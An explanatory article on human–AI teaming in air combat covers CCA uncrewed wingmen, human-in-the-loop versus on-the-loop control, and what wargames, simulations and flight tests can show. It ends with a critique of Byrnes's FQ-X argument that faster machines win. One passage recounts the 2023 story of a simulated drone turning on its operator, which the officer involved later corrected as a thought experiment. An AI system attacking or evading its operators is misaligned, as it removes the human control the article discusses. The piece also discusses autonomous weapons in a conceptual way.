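# Human–AI teaming in air combat: what scenarios show about machine speed and human judgement

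## How air combat works and what a human–AI team is

Human–AI teaming in air combat means dividing the work of an aerial fight between people and software. The people are pilots and the controllers who work at radar screens on the ground or in the air. The software might fly an aircraft, with or without a person aboard, advise a pilot, or draw up a plan. Pilots have used autopilots and missile-warning equipment for decades, but air forces now consider handing over tasks such as manoeuvring against an opponent or working out which aircraft should attack which target. Whether a task suits software depends a good deal on the stage of the fight.

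### One engagement, step by step

Suppose two fighters are on patrol. One pilot, the flight lead, commands the pair and the other flies as wingman. A controller, on the ground or aboard a large radar aircraft, watches a much wider area than either pilot can. (This is a simplified version, and air forces differ in how they split the authority.)

The engagement starts with detection. A radar picks up an aircraft, or a receiver picks up that aircraft's radar emissions, and the controller passes the contact to the pair by radio or data link. The flight lead already has to decide whether to switch on a fighter's radar, which would help to find the other side but also give away the fighter's position.

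The next step is combat identification, which means deciding whether the detected aircraft is hostile, friendly, neutral or unknown. The controller and the pilots consider its flight path, what its radar emissions resemble and whether it answers a coded electronic query. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't answer either, so the lack of an answer doesn't show that the aircraft is hostile. The rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fire, determine who may declare it hostile. This is often the controller or a higher commander, but sometimes the pilot.

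Commitment is the decision to leave the patrol and go after the contact. The controller usually orders or recommends it, and the flight lead decides the height, the formation and who takes which target. Committing burns fuel and leaves the patrol area uncovered, but the pair can still turn back.

A launch is different because nobody can count on calling a missile back. The pilot fires once he has permission and a reasonable shot. If the missile is a long-range radar-guided one, his aircraft or another normally keeps sending it updates on the target until its own radar takes over. He therefore has to choose between staying pointed roughly at the enemy to keep updating the missile and turning away to protect himself.

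The pilot may have to turn away anyway, because the other side may have fired too. To defend himself, he turns hard, dives, and releases flares or chaff (strips that reflect radar) to draw the missile away. A warning from the controller is about the only outside help he can get. The flight lead again decides when to withdraw, based on fuel, remaining missiles and the controller's reports of new arrivals. Withdrawing is also dangerous, because a fighter flying home has its tail to the enemy.

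Two fighters flying head-on at 300 metres per second each, about the speed of sound at high altitude, close at 600 metres per second and would cover a 60-kilometre gap in about 100 seconds. Each choice has its own decision window, which opens when someone can first make the choice and closes when it no longer affects the outcome. Identification may have begun ten minutes earlier on the controller's screen, while the window for evading a missile may last only a few seconds.

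### Range, missiles and the OODA loop

Air forces divide air combat by distance. Within visual range (WVR), pilots are close enough to see each other. They fight with guns and short-range missiles in what most people call a dogfight, turning tightly as their relative positions change from one second to the next. Beyond visual range (BVR), aircraft find each other with sensors and fight with long-range missiles. A BVR pilot works from symbols on a display, some of them late or wrong, and may never see the target itself. A BVR fight can become a WVR one if both sides survive the missiles and neither leaves.

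The weapon engagement zone is the region around a target from which a given missile or gun has a useful chance of hitting it. For a missile, the zone extends further in front of a moving target than behind it. Suppose a hypothetical missile averages 900 metres per second and has 60 seconds of useful flight. If the target flies straight towards the launcher at 300 metres per second, it covers part of the distance itself, so the missile can reach it from (900 + 300) × 60 metres, or 72 kilometres. If the target flies directly away at the same speed, the missile has to chase it and can reach it from only (900 − 300) × 60 metres, or 36 kilometres. The shape of a real zone is more complicated because missiles burn their fuel early and then slow down, and they go further when the launching aircraft is high and fast.

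Even in this simplified version, whether a missile reaches its target depends partly on what the target does. A shot from 60 kilometres at an approaching target is well inside the zone, but it falls short if the target turns round at launch. A computer can do the calculations faster than any pilot, but a person or a machine still has to guess what the other pilot will do.

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. A pilot observes a radar contact, then orients by working out what it means, given the pilot's training, the briefing and what happened a minute ago. The pilot then decides and acts, which changes the situation, and the cycle starts again while the opponent goes through the same process. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, use the loop to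 show where decision-support software fits. Programs that sort sensor data and build a picture of the situation help people to observe and orient, and programs that rank options help them to decide. The claim that the side which completes the loop faster will win needs a separate argument, because the loop only describes how fighting proceeds.

### Software that goes by the name of AI

In that article, Wood and colleagues want people to name the system they mean, because a criticism of one kind of system often doesn't apply to another. At least four kinds matter in air combat.

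The oldest kind is software that follows fixed rules. An engineer might write a rule that if the warning receiver reports a certain type of missile, the aircraft releases a particular pattern of flares. Testers can check such rules one at a time, but the software may fail in a situation that no rule covers. Simple software can still have a lot of freedom. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says it arguably met the Pentagon's technical definition of an autonomous weapon.

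In reinforcement learning, developers instead specify what counts as success, and the software develops its own manoeuvres by acting many times in simulation and being rewarded for good results. The German company Helsing used this method for Centaur, which flew a Saab Gripen E fighter against a second Gripen flown by a pilot. According to the company, Centaur can "learn, in only 24 hours, decades of virtual air combat experience". Because this practice took place in a simulator, the software learned to beat simulated opponents under simulated physics.

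Planning tools produce a course of action, a proposed plan that assigns aircraft, weapons and timing to a tactical problem. Wood and colleagues recount that militaries have used decision-support programs since the 1970s, at first with elaborate hand-built decision trees and more recently with models that learn from data. A language model learns from large amounts of text. Vendors offer these models for drafting reports and briefings and for explaining a developing situation in plain words, so their role is closer to planning than to flying the aircraft.

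The four kinds fail in different ways. With advisory software, Wood and colleagues worry mostly about the person using it, who may show automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking or to miss what it does not report) or be tempted to hand over a decision about killing. With weapons that select their own targets, they worry mostly about whether the weapon works reliably. That split seems a little too simple for air combat, because an aircraft that finds a target, recommends a shot and waits for a pilot's approval has both problems.

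### Kinds of team

Research on human–AI teams has a similar naming problem. The usual definitions require people and software to depend on one another, contribute different abilities and work towards a common goal. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 53 experimental papers and found five quite different types of team. One study of a human–AI team had a person and a face-recognition program controlling entry to a building, while another had two people and an AI taking reconnaissance photographs from the air. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings from one such case readily apply to another. The same caution applies within air combat, where four arrangements are common enough to need distinguishing.

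In the closest form of human–AI team, software flies the pilot's own aircraft. The Gripen test was of this type, with a person on board to supervise. Test programmes usually call this person a safety pilot, who can take control from the software at any moment. The safety pilot also feels the physical forces of every manoeuvre the software makes.

Software can also advise a pilot who is still flying the aircraft. It might display the weapon engagement zone, or recommend firing now or turning away. The pilot can ignore this advice, at least if there is time to think about it before acting.

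An uncrewed wingman is an aircraft with no one aboard that flies missions with crewed fighters. The US Air Force calls its version Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) and plans to use them for strikes, reconnaissance and jamming. *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, uses "autonomous" to mean that these aircraft can follow orders and take part in complex missions without step-by-step instructions. This modest definition fits what the prototypes have done in public. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026) describes a flight in which an operator at a ground console sent mission commands to a CCA prototype, the YFQ-42A, whose software carried them out for more than four hours. The result, reported by the manufacturer, is decent evidence that the software can follow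 commands in the air, but little evidence of how a fighter pilot would manage one such aircraft, let alone several, in a fight.

Wingmen also vary in how much they depend on their radio link. A tethered aircraft needs a working link to a controller to continue its mission, while an untethered one can continue without it.

In the fourth arrangement, the software helps the controllers, who are further from the fight. A planning aid might take the positions of a dozen friendly aircraft and a dozen hostile ones and suggest where each friendly aircraft should go. No pilot acts on the suggestion until the controller accepts it and passes it on, and the pilot may not know that software was involved.

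### In the loop and on the loop

These arrangements don't determine how much say the person has. People in the field say a human is "in the loop" if the machine waits for a person's approval, and "on the loop" if it acts unless a person stops it.

A human is in the loop when an uncrewed wingman needs a pilot's approval before it can fire a missile at a hostile aircraft within range. By contrast, a large crewed aircraft could carry small interceptors that launch automatically at incoming missiles unless a crew member monitoring the system switches it off. If the person is busy, confused or out of contact, the wingman doesn't fire, but the interceptors still launch.

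The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which governs such weapons in the United States, uses different main categories. Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised ones. The directive requires all of them to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't specify what level is appropriate. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive waives that review for operator-supervised systems that defend a crewed platform against sudden or massed attack, as long as they engage objects and not people, so the imagined interceptor would probably be exempt.

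The boundary is blurry in practice. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, and one of the Pentagon's examples is a particular flight of enemy aircraft. One approval could therefore cover four aircraft. If the four then scatter and mix with others, it is unclear which aircraft the approval still covers. Just Security raises the same difficulty about a tank formation that breaks up before the weapons arrive. Policy can also move a system from one category to the other without a change in hardware. Anduril, one of the CCA manufacturers, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each engagement. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but no new version appears to be public yet.

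### Uncrewed wingmen in December 2026

The United States is flying CCA prototypes but has no CCAs in operational service. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* reports that General Atomics and Anduril won contracts in June 2026 to develop and produce the first models. More than 150 aircraft are due by the end of the decade, and a main software supplier is to be chosen by summer 2027. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that both prototypes have now fired a missile, Anduril's in July and General Atomics' in November. The targets were digital, so the shots tested launching a missile more than destroying a target. Trevithick and Altman's *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (2026) reports that four prototypes flew from Nevada to Florida for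 Emerald Flag, where they are to work with crewed fighters in a large exercise for the first time. The Air Force has told DefenseScoop that it will release only limited details about the exercise. Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which began as an Australian project and is outside the CCA programme, had already flown with an F-15EX fighter at the Valiant Shield exercise earlier in the year, according to D'Urso's *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together...* (2026).

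## What thought experiments, wargames, simulations and flight tests can each show

Air forces can't stage a war to test a human–AI team, so they rely on substitutes. The cheapest is a vignette, a short written account of an imagined engagement. In a tabletop wargame, people plan and make decisions for both sides, but nobody flies. A computer simulation can run a fight thousands of times without people, or include pilots in simulated cockpits. A flight test uses real aircraft, usually against an enemy that is at least partly pretend.

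Suppose an uncrewed wingman finds a hostile aircraft and requests permission to fire, and the pilot has 20 seconds to decide. Thought experiments, wargames, simulations and flight tests can all address whether the pilot will answer in time.

### Written vignettes

In a vignette, the writer decides how long the pilot takes to answer. If the pilot is busy evading a missile and answers after 25 seconds, the wingman loses its shot. If the pilot answers after 12 seconds, it fires. Neither version is evidence of how long pilots take, but the story may draw attention to something planners had missed, for example, that nobody has decided what the wingman should do while it waits. A vignette can also show what follows from its own assumptions, such as how much closer two aircraft will be when the 20 seconds are up.

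A vignette can't show how likely its events are, though a vivid one makes them feel likely. Readers may remember the FQ-X, an uncrewed fighter imagined by Michael Byrnes, and forget that it was imaginary. People who mistake a vignette for a test treat the writer's choices as something the software did. In 2023 news outlets reported that a drone had turned on its operator in a US Air Force simulation. According to PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all*, the officer who told the story soon corrected it, saying it was a thought experiment and adding, "We've never run that experiment".

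### Tabletop wargames

In a wargame, several people make the decisions, and some of them are trying to defeat the others. The organisers fix the date, the place, the forces and what the equipment can do. A blue team usually plays the organisers' own side and a red team plays the enemy. When the teams' plans conflict, an adjudicator decides what happened, using judgement, a rule book, a computer model or a mixture of these.

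A wargame mainly produces a record of what the players chose and why. Experienced pilots might argue for ten minutes and then refuse to send uncrewed wingmen that need a pilot's permission into an area where the enemy can jam the radio. That would be worth knowing before buying them. The game wouldn't show how often a pilot can answer a request within 20 seconds, because the players don't have to answer that quickly.

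### The Mitchell Institute's defence of Taiwan

In July 2023 the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, a think tank near Washington, ran a wargame about a Chinese attack on Taiwan in 2030. *The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare* (Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman, 2024) describes how Air Force and defence-industry experts formed three teams, each planning one part of the American air campaign. The first team had to clear away Chinese fighters and the KJ-500 radar aircraft that direct them before American strikes. The second had to protect American radar and refuelling aircraft from long-range attack. The third had to suppress the air defences on three groups of Chinese warships north-east of the Taiwan Strait.

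The game had two moves, the first covering the first two days of the war and the second the next two weeks. Specialists on China played the red team. They watched the blue teams plan, looked for weaknesses in their bases and supplies, and devised countermeasures, according to the Mitchell Institute's briefing slides, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Operations*.

Each blue team could ask for crewed fighters, MQ-9 drones and ten imaginary types of CCA. The players had no time to design their own CCAs, so they chose from a catalogue that grew out of a 2022 game. It listed each type's range, sensors, weapons, stealth, take-off needs and estimated price, which ranged from $2 million to more than $40 million. The CCA-5, for instance, was about the size of a cruise missile, had no landing gear and carried two air-to-air missiles. A bomber, a fighter or a ground crew could launch it,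 and it could fly more than 1,200 kilometres.

All three teams sent uncrewed aircraft in first. The team clearing fighters planned an opening wave of 110 CCA-5s and 30 jamming aircraft. Some of the CCA-5s would listen for Chinese radars, some would imitate formations of crewed fighters to make the defenders waste missiles, and others would lie in wait for the KJ-500s. F-22s and F-35s would follow, with two larger, reusable CCAs for each fighter. The team protecting the radar aircraft timed its second wave to arrive when the Chinese fighters that had reacted to the first would be low on fuel. The anti-ship team planned to provoke the warships into switching on their radars and then attack from several directions.

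The red team attacked the airfields with large missile strikes. To be harder to hit, the blue teams spread their CCAs across small sites in places such as the Philippines and Japan's Ryukyu Islands. The team protecting the radar aircraft planned to use camouflage and keep moving its CCAs. But dispersed sites need more people and deliveries than a few big bases do, and transport aircraft would already be overstretched. Wargames are good at exposing this sort of difficulty because one group of people looks for problems in another group's plan.

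The teams together requested 562 CCAs for the first two days, 402 of them CCA-5s. For the next two weeks they moved towards reusable aircraft that could carry more missiles. No team requested either of the two most expensive types, which could fly supersonically and manoeuvre like fighters. The players reasoned that at those prices the Air Force might as well buy more F-35s. They also concluded that an armed CCA must be able to survive long enough to reach its launch point, and that CCAs should sometimes lead an attack instead of always escorting crewed aircraft.

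### What the players could not find out

The players chose how to use the CCAs, but how well the CCAs performed was assumed. The catalogue gave no error rates, and it listed automatic target recognition among one type's sensors. The team protecting the radar aircraft simply requested 52 CCA-5s that could do one of the hardest jobs in air combat, identifying other aircraft without their cooperation.

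Autonomy worked in much the same way. The organisers told players to assume that jamming would badly degrade long-distance radio links near the Taiwan Strait, and players then decided how much independence their aircraft needed. In 2022 they had wanted as much as possible, while a similar group in 2023 mostly wanted "just enough". Gunzinger and colleagues think the change could reflect a better understanding of autonomy. It could also reflect different players or different missions. One team remarked that a high level of autonomy could go on any CCA "at roughly a fixed rate", and nothing at the table could have proved it wrong. (Other players did point out that checking the code would cost more than the hardware.)

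Even the human role was a little unclear. The team that sent the 110 CCA-5s called its arrangement "human-on-the-loop", yet controllers had to review sensor data from the aircraft before any attack, which sounds more like a human in the loop. The same team discussed at length when a CCA should be free to hunt on its own.

Even in a rough calculation, the number of hits depends heavily on the inputs. If each of the 110 CCA-5s fired both its missiles, there would be 220 shots. Suppose, hypothetically, that 90% of the aircraft reach their launch points, 80% of those pick a genuine enemy and half the missiles hit. That gives 220 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 79 hits. If the first two figures are both 50% instead, there are about 28. The published report gives the CCA-5 two missiles in most places but three in one diagram, and a third missile on each aircraft would add 110 shots. That discrepancy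 would change the result of any simulation, though it hardly affects a discussion about how to use such an aircraft.

The game therefore tested concepts of use, though some coverage made it sound like a test of the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargames Show CCA Could Have Huge Influence in a Pacific War* reports that the CCAs sharply reduced the risk to crewed aircraft by drawing Chinese missiles. That result depends on China being unable to tell a cheap decoy from something more dangerous. Gunzinger and colleagues state this as fact, but the game could not test it. If Chinese radar operators learned to tell the difference, the decoys would draw far fewer missiles. Trimble's headline, *In Private Wargame, Low-Cost CCAs Prove Most Popular*, is more exact because the game could measure popularity with the players.

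The players and organisers also had interests in the outcome. Defense One's *Robot wingmen vs. China* notes that defence companies sponsor the institute, an affiliate of the Air & Space Forces Association. Executives from the drone makers General Atomics and Kratos took part in the game and spoke at the report's release. These interests don't make the players' reasoning wrong, but their unanimous view that CCAs would not reduce the need for crewed fighters is weaker evidence because many of them worked for the service or the industry that stood to gain from both.

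### Why the organisers think it was worth doing

Gunzinger and colleagues set out to explore how large numbers of CCAs might help crewed aircraft and to inform Congress, industry and the public, rather than to test software. There is a good argument for exploring such uses early, because engineers have to settle an aircraft's range, payload and price long before its software is finished, and they can easily build something that nobody wants.

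Assuming that the software works also makes some findings more convincing than others. The players rejected the most expensive CCAs even though the organisers had in effect guaranteed that they would work. Worse software would only have made those aircraft less attractive, so the rejection is fairly convincing if the prices are about right. The players' enthusiasm for the CCA-5 is less convincing, because they might have liked it less if its software had made errors at a realistic rate.

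The supply problem also led to a follow-up exercise that July, in which more than 60 participants examined how the logistics of dispersed bases should affect the design of CCAs (Mitchell Institute, 2024). The Aviationist's *Wargame Shows How CCAs Could Take On China* (2025) calls the result the most concrete vision so far of how CCAs would fight Chinese forces in the western Pacific.

### More recent wargames

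Later games have varied the inputs or tried to make adjudication more rigorous. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight* describes a Mitchell Institute game set in 2035, in which two blue teams faced the same war with different forces. One had the Air Force that current plans would produce. The other had fewer fighters in total but more bombers, CCAs and radar aircraft, plus the new F-47 fighter. The organisers judged that the first team's approach would fail and that the second team might have stopped the invasion, though neither could sustain a long war. Comparing two forces shows more than testing one, but these forces differed in several ways at once, so the game can't show how much the extra CCAs contributed.

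In June 2026 the institute asked 70 players in three regional teams to compete for the same aircraft during simultaneous crises in 2036. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rebuilding the U.S. Air Force for Multi-Theater Conflict* (2026) reports that the players found the planned force too small. The scenario left out Navy and Marine Corps combat aircraft, which may account for part of the shortage.

*USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) describes the Air Force's GE 26 wargame, in which more than 150 participants completed more than six 24-hour moves over two weeks in March. Physics-based models helped to adjudicate the moves, and software called WarMatrix recorded decisions and evidence. A physics model can show that a plan sends aircraft further than their fuel allows, but it can't determine whether a future identification program would have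 recognised its target unless someone supplies the error rate.

A month later the Air Force held a game about its doctrine for 2035, in which teams had to choose which technologies to fund before they could use them. They also argued about which decisions machines could take over. The LeMay Center's *AFD35 Wargame Pressure-Tests Tomorrow's Doctrine* says the exercise was valuable mainly for how the teams reasoned and was never meant to have one right answer. In May, by contrast, operators in Las Vegas worked with real AI tools for command and control and gave the developers feedback on the spot, according to DefenseScoop (2026). In that kind of game, players can discover the software's shortcomings as they use it.

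### Simulations with no people in them

In a simulation without people, programmers specify how aircraft, sensors and missiles behave, and can then change one thing at a time and run the fight again. To simulate the wingman waiting for permission, they also have to specify how long the pilot takes to answer. If they assume between 5 and 30 seconds, with all times equally likely, the answer arrives within the 20-second window in (20 − 5) ÷ (30 − 5), or 60%, of runs. If they assume 10 to 40 seconds, the figure drops to 33%. Ten thousand runs would give a precise estimate of either percentage but wouldn't show which assumption is right.

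Such a simulation can leave much of the fight fixed. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) used reinforcement learning to train software agents for two-against-two beyond-visual-range fights between simulated F-16s. The aircraft started head-on, 20 to 60 nautical miles apart, and stayed at the same altitude throughout. The agents learned only how to steer and how fast to fly during the engagement. Hand-written rules handled threats, collision avoidance and the trip home, and the opponents followed fixed rules written by experts.

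The main score rewarded pointing at the enemy while the enemy pointed elsewhere, with a bonus for having more speed in that position. It didn't include the chance of a kill. The best of the four training methods reached high scores quickly, and Brazilian fighter pilots who watched recordings recognised teamwork from their own training. This is decent evidence that a reward shared by the whole team can produce cooperation. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that the fights took place in two dimensions, that the software may have learned to beat one predictable opponent, and that nobody compared its behaviour with real flight data.

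### Simulators that mix people and trained agents

Putting pilots into the simulation lets researchers measure how people respond, which is otherwise one of the biggest assumptions. They can interrupt a pilot with a request from the wingman and time the answer, then repeat the test while the pilot is evading a missile. The aircraft and sensors are still models, but the pilot can hesitate, misread the display or do something the programmers did not anticipate. DARPA's AlphaDogfight contest, which matched software against a human pilot in simulated dogfights, was a well-known early example.

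In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built in which several people can fly with or against several AI agents. They first trained the agents in their own flight simulator, partly by having them fight copies of themselves. Each agent learned separate ways of flying to attack, to get behind an enemy and to escape, and a separate "commander" program learned when to switch between them. The team then connected the agents to VR-Forces, a simulator that defence organisations already use, where people can join them using a joystick.

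A simulation in which people fly with the working software is closer to a test than a wargame is, because the software's skill is no longer taken from a catalogue of capabilities. If an agent loses track of a target, the human teammate has to cope with it. A human opponent can look for a weakness and use it again in the next fight, which a scripted opponent won't do. The pilot can also fly the same scenario with and without the software, so researchers can see whether the team does better than the person alone.

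The system of Selmonaj and colleagues makes such experiments possible, but they haven't yet reported any. Their agents won 80% of ten-against-ten fights against other software, which picked among the three ways of flying for each aircraft with fixed probabilities. Feedback from real pilots is still to come. A simulator also can't reproduce everything that affects how a pilot behaves. A pilot who knows that nobody will die may be more or less willing to accept a wingman's advice.

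*How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that the Air Force wants similar agents for its wargames and has asked companies for ones that could represent every unit in a game and play with or against people. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis, admitted that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate", and suggested that AI imitations of commanders might help. They might, but an imitation Chinese commander would reflect what its builders believe about Chinese commanders, so the game would still contain an assumption, and one harder to spot than a line in a catalogue.

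### Flight tests

A flight test replaces models with real engines, sensors and radios, so it can reveal faults that the simulator missed. For example, a data link that always worked in simulation may drop out when the aircraft banks. In November 2026, CCAs running Shield AI's Hivemind software flew in formation and carried out beyond-visual-range tactics for the first time (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). This is good evidence that Hivemind can coordinate those aircraft in the air. It doesn't show how Hivemind would perform against an enemy trying to deceive it, because testers control the airspace, limit the risks and often use digital targets.

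Large exercises such as Emerald Flag, the subject of Trevithick's *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (2026), give people more freedom, but safety rules still apply and colleagues play the opposing side.

Flights are also expensive, so there are few of them. Suppose the software completes ten similar flights without a serious error. Its true error rate could still be as high as 26% per flight, because software with that error rate would complete ten flights without a serious error about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). A simulation can supply thousands more runs, but only if someone has checked it against the flights.

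This is the best reason to use the methods together. Researchers could time pilots' answers in a simulator, feed those times into a simulation without people, check a few cases in flight tests and give wargame players the resulting figures instead of guesses. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* recommends something similar for the control of CCAs, with more wargames and a faster series of experiments alongside them.

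### A checklist for reading a scenario

- Who made the decisions? It could have been a writer, a team of players, a program or a pilot with seconds to spare.
- Which abilities did the organisers supply? Look especially for detection, identification, working radio links and price.
- Could the opponent adapt, and was it trying to win?
- What did anyone actually measure? A preference, a training score and a missile hit are very different results.
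- How many times did they run it, and with how many different people?
- Did the assumptions favour the conclusion? An idea that fails under generous assumptions is probably a bad one, while an idea that succeeds under them still needs a test.

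## The argument that the faster decision-maker wins

The fullest published case for machine superiority in air combat is a vignette in *Nightfall* (Byrnes, 2014) about an imaginary uncrewed fighter called the FQ-X. Michael Byrnes was then a US Air Force captain who taught crews to fly the MQ-9, an armed drone that people control from the ground. He compared crewed fighters taking on an aircraft like the FQ-X to the Charge of the Light Brigade, the doomed British cavalry attack of 1854.

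### FQ-X and its imaginary fight

FQ-X is small, light and fast. Its skin contains metamaterials, synthetic structures that bend radar waves around an object instead of reflecting them, so enemy radars struggle to find it. Carbon-nanotube composites make the frame strong, and with no pilot aboard, it can turn harder than a human body could withstand. Graphics processors, the chips that draw video-game images, handle its radar signals. Byrnes liked these cheap commercial chips because he thought finding an enemy aircraft was mainly a contest of computing power.

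At long range, FQ-X searches with radar pulses too weak for the enemy's receiver to detect, while its skin makes it hard for enemy missiles to lock on. If a missile gets close anyway, decoys or a defensive laser respond within milliseconds. FQ-X then closes to gun range and outmanoeuvres the crewed fighter. Once it has clearance to engage, it fires an explosive round into a critical part, such as the front of the engine's compressor. It shares what it learns from the fight with other drones. If the enemy shoots it down, a ground station keeps the data from its last moments, so Byrnes thought the same tactic might never work twice.

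Byrnes has his aircraft close to gun range, an odd choice for one that missiles can rarely hit, because pilots think of close manoeuvring as an art. He reasoned that a machine that won there would probably win the simpler parts of air combat too. People still reason this way. The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies* quotes an unnamed source: "If you can autonomously dogfight, then you can do pretty much anything else." This is doubtful, since dogfighting is hard for people partly because they have to judge angles and speeds in a fraction of a second, which computers do well, while deciding whether a distant radar contact is an enemy is hard for different reasons.

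Byrnes concluded from this one fight that a single FQ-X with a few hundred rounds and enough fuel could wipe out an entire fleet. Two rounds would cost about $20, compared with roughly $300,000 for a short-range missile.

He is more cautious in his footnotes. He called the gun's aiming system the hardest thing to design after the AI itself and the biggest risk to the project, because if it didn't work, engineers would have to redesign the whole aircraft. He also rated the technology at level three, roughly a laboratory proof of concept, on the Pentagon's nine-level readiness scale.

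### The argument in premises

Without the exotic materials, the argument looks like this:

1. Air combat goes to the side with the faster accurate decision cycle.
2. Machines are faster at every step of that cycle.
3. Machines lose no accuracy in making sense of the situation.
4. **Thus:** crewed fighters lose to machines.

Byrnes took the first premise from Boyd's OODA loop. FQ-X doesn't really test it, because the aircraft also detects the enemy first, turns harder and rarely misses with its gun. A pilot with ordinary reactions would probably win most fights in an aircraft like that. A fairer thought experiment would put a person in one FQ-X and software in another, and limit both to turns that a person can survive. The software might still win, but the reader could then attribute the win to its faster decisions.

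Byrnes (2015) raised a similar puzzle in a sequel, *Dark Horizon*, asking which of two robot aircraft would win if they had the same software and processing power. Neither would decide faster, so he answered that the winner would be the one that was better prepared and equipped and met an opportunity first. Those advantages still matter when one side is slightly faster. A slow pilot who fires from outside the enemy's range may never need to react quickly. The first premise therefore seems right when the sides are otherwise about equal, but much less reliable when they aren't.

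The second premise is hard to dispute if it concerns only reaction time. People take 200 to 300 milliseconds to respond to a simple stimulus, and Byrnes wrote that a machine could make millions of corrections in that time. But he also made the broader claim that "every step in OODA that we can do, they will do better."

Some steps depend on more than processing speed. The radar that Byrnes gave FQ-X works by collecting weak echoes over time, so the software has to wait for enough of them however fast its chips are. The aircraft also needs time to move. Byrnes wrote of pushing the OODA loop to "nanosecond resolution", but two fighters closing at 1,200 miles per hour get only about half a thousandth of a millimetre nearer in a nanosecond, which is too little to be worth reacting to.

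If a person decides during the fight whether to clear FQ-X to engage, its decision cycle also includes the time that person takes to answer. At the same closing speed, a five-second wait brings the aircraft 8,800 feet closer together, or more than a mile and a half.

### How much a quarter of a second matters

How much a delay matters depends on how much of the decision window it uses, because a choice made after the window closes no longer affects the outcome. For two aircraft flying straight at each other, the window is at most the distance between them divided by their closing speed.

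Suppose two fighters are 2,000 feet apart and closing at 1,200 miles per hour, or 1,760 feet per second. They will meet in about 1.1 seconds. A pilot who takes a quarter of a second to react uses about 22% of that time, and the aircraft are 440 feet closer before he acts. The aircraft also takes time to respond to its controls. If that takes half a second (an invented figure), the pilot has only about 0.64 seconds to act, and his reaction uses 39% of it. Software that reacts in a few milliseconds has a big advantage here, though a good pilot will have planned the turn before getting this close.

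If the fighters are 40 nautical miles apart and closing at 1,200 knots, they meet in two minutes, and the same quarter-second reaction takes about 0.2% of that time. The pilot might have to act well before they meet. If he has to fire or turn away by the time they are 25 nautical miles apart, for example, he has 45 seconds, and his reaction still takes less than 1% of that.

A quarter-second's share of the window is inversely proportional to distance. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, it drops to 1% when the aircraft are about eight miles apart, roughly the farthest a pilot could hope to see another fighter. Fast reactions therefore matter mostly in close fights and in the last seconds before a missile arrives.

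A reaction is a response the pilot already knows, such as turning hard when a missile warning sounds. Deliberation means working out what is happening and comparing the options, and unlike a reaction, it can take up all the time available. With two minutes available, the flight lead might spend 20 seconds comparing a radar track with the controller's report, 30 seconds waiting while the controller checks with another unit, and 40 seconds agreeing with the wingman who will take which target. That comes to 90 seconds, or 75% of the window, before anyone has fired or turned. A faster processor on the aircraft won't shorten the time spent waiting for other people.

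Speed can still help at long range, but eliminating the reaction time would save only a quarter of a second. Software that did the 20-second comparison in one second would save 19 seconds, which is the sort of gain the Air Force looks for in its planning experiments. The gain would be real only if the software's comparison were as good as the pilot's.

Rushing this part can be dangerous. DSIAC's *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* lists too little time for deliberation and too much trust in the machine among the problems behind friendly-fire incidents with air-defence systems. Byrnes's figure of 200 to 300 milliseconds applies to simple stimuli, so it does not show how long this sort of thinking takes or whether a machine can do it.

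### Making sense of the situation

Byrnes expected critics to attack the third premise. He quoted James Jinnette, an Air Force colonel, who had argued in 2009 that no one could fully trust a computer with the decision to fire, because the decision draws on too many sources and an enemy could jam or fake them too easily. Byrnes replied that Jinnette hadn't discussed any specific technical problem, and that software was advancing faster than Jinnette allowed for. The best example was software that James McGrew, a former F-15 pilot, developed at MIT in 2008. It learned to manoeuvre into a firing position without being given examples of a pilot's tactics.

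That is relevant to manoeuvring but does little to answer Jinnette's objection. The flight path that Byrnes reproduced would fit in a large room, and the exercise was prearranged against a known opponent. McGrew's software could learn to get behind the other aircraft without having to determine whether it was an enemy.

Byrnes also replied that air-to-air combat is an "extremely sterile environment" compared with ground attack. An aircraft stands out against an empty sky more clearly than a truck does in a town, and there are fairly settled rules for identifying it. The comparison is fair, but identifying an aircraft can still be difficult, because a radar may track it perfectly without showing whose it is.

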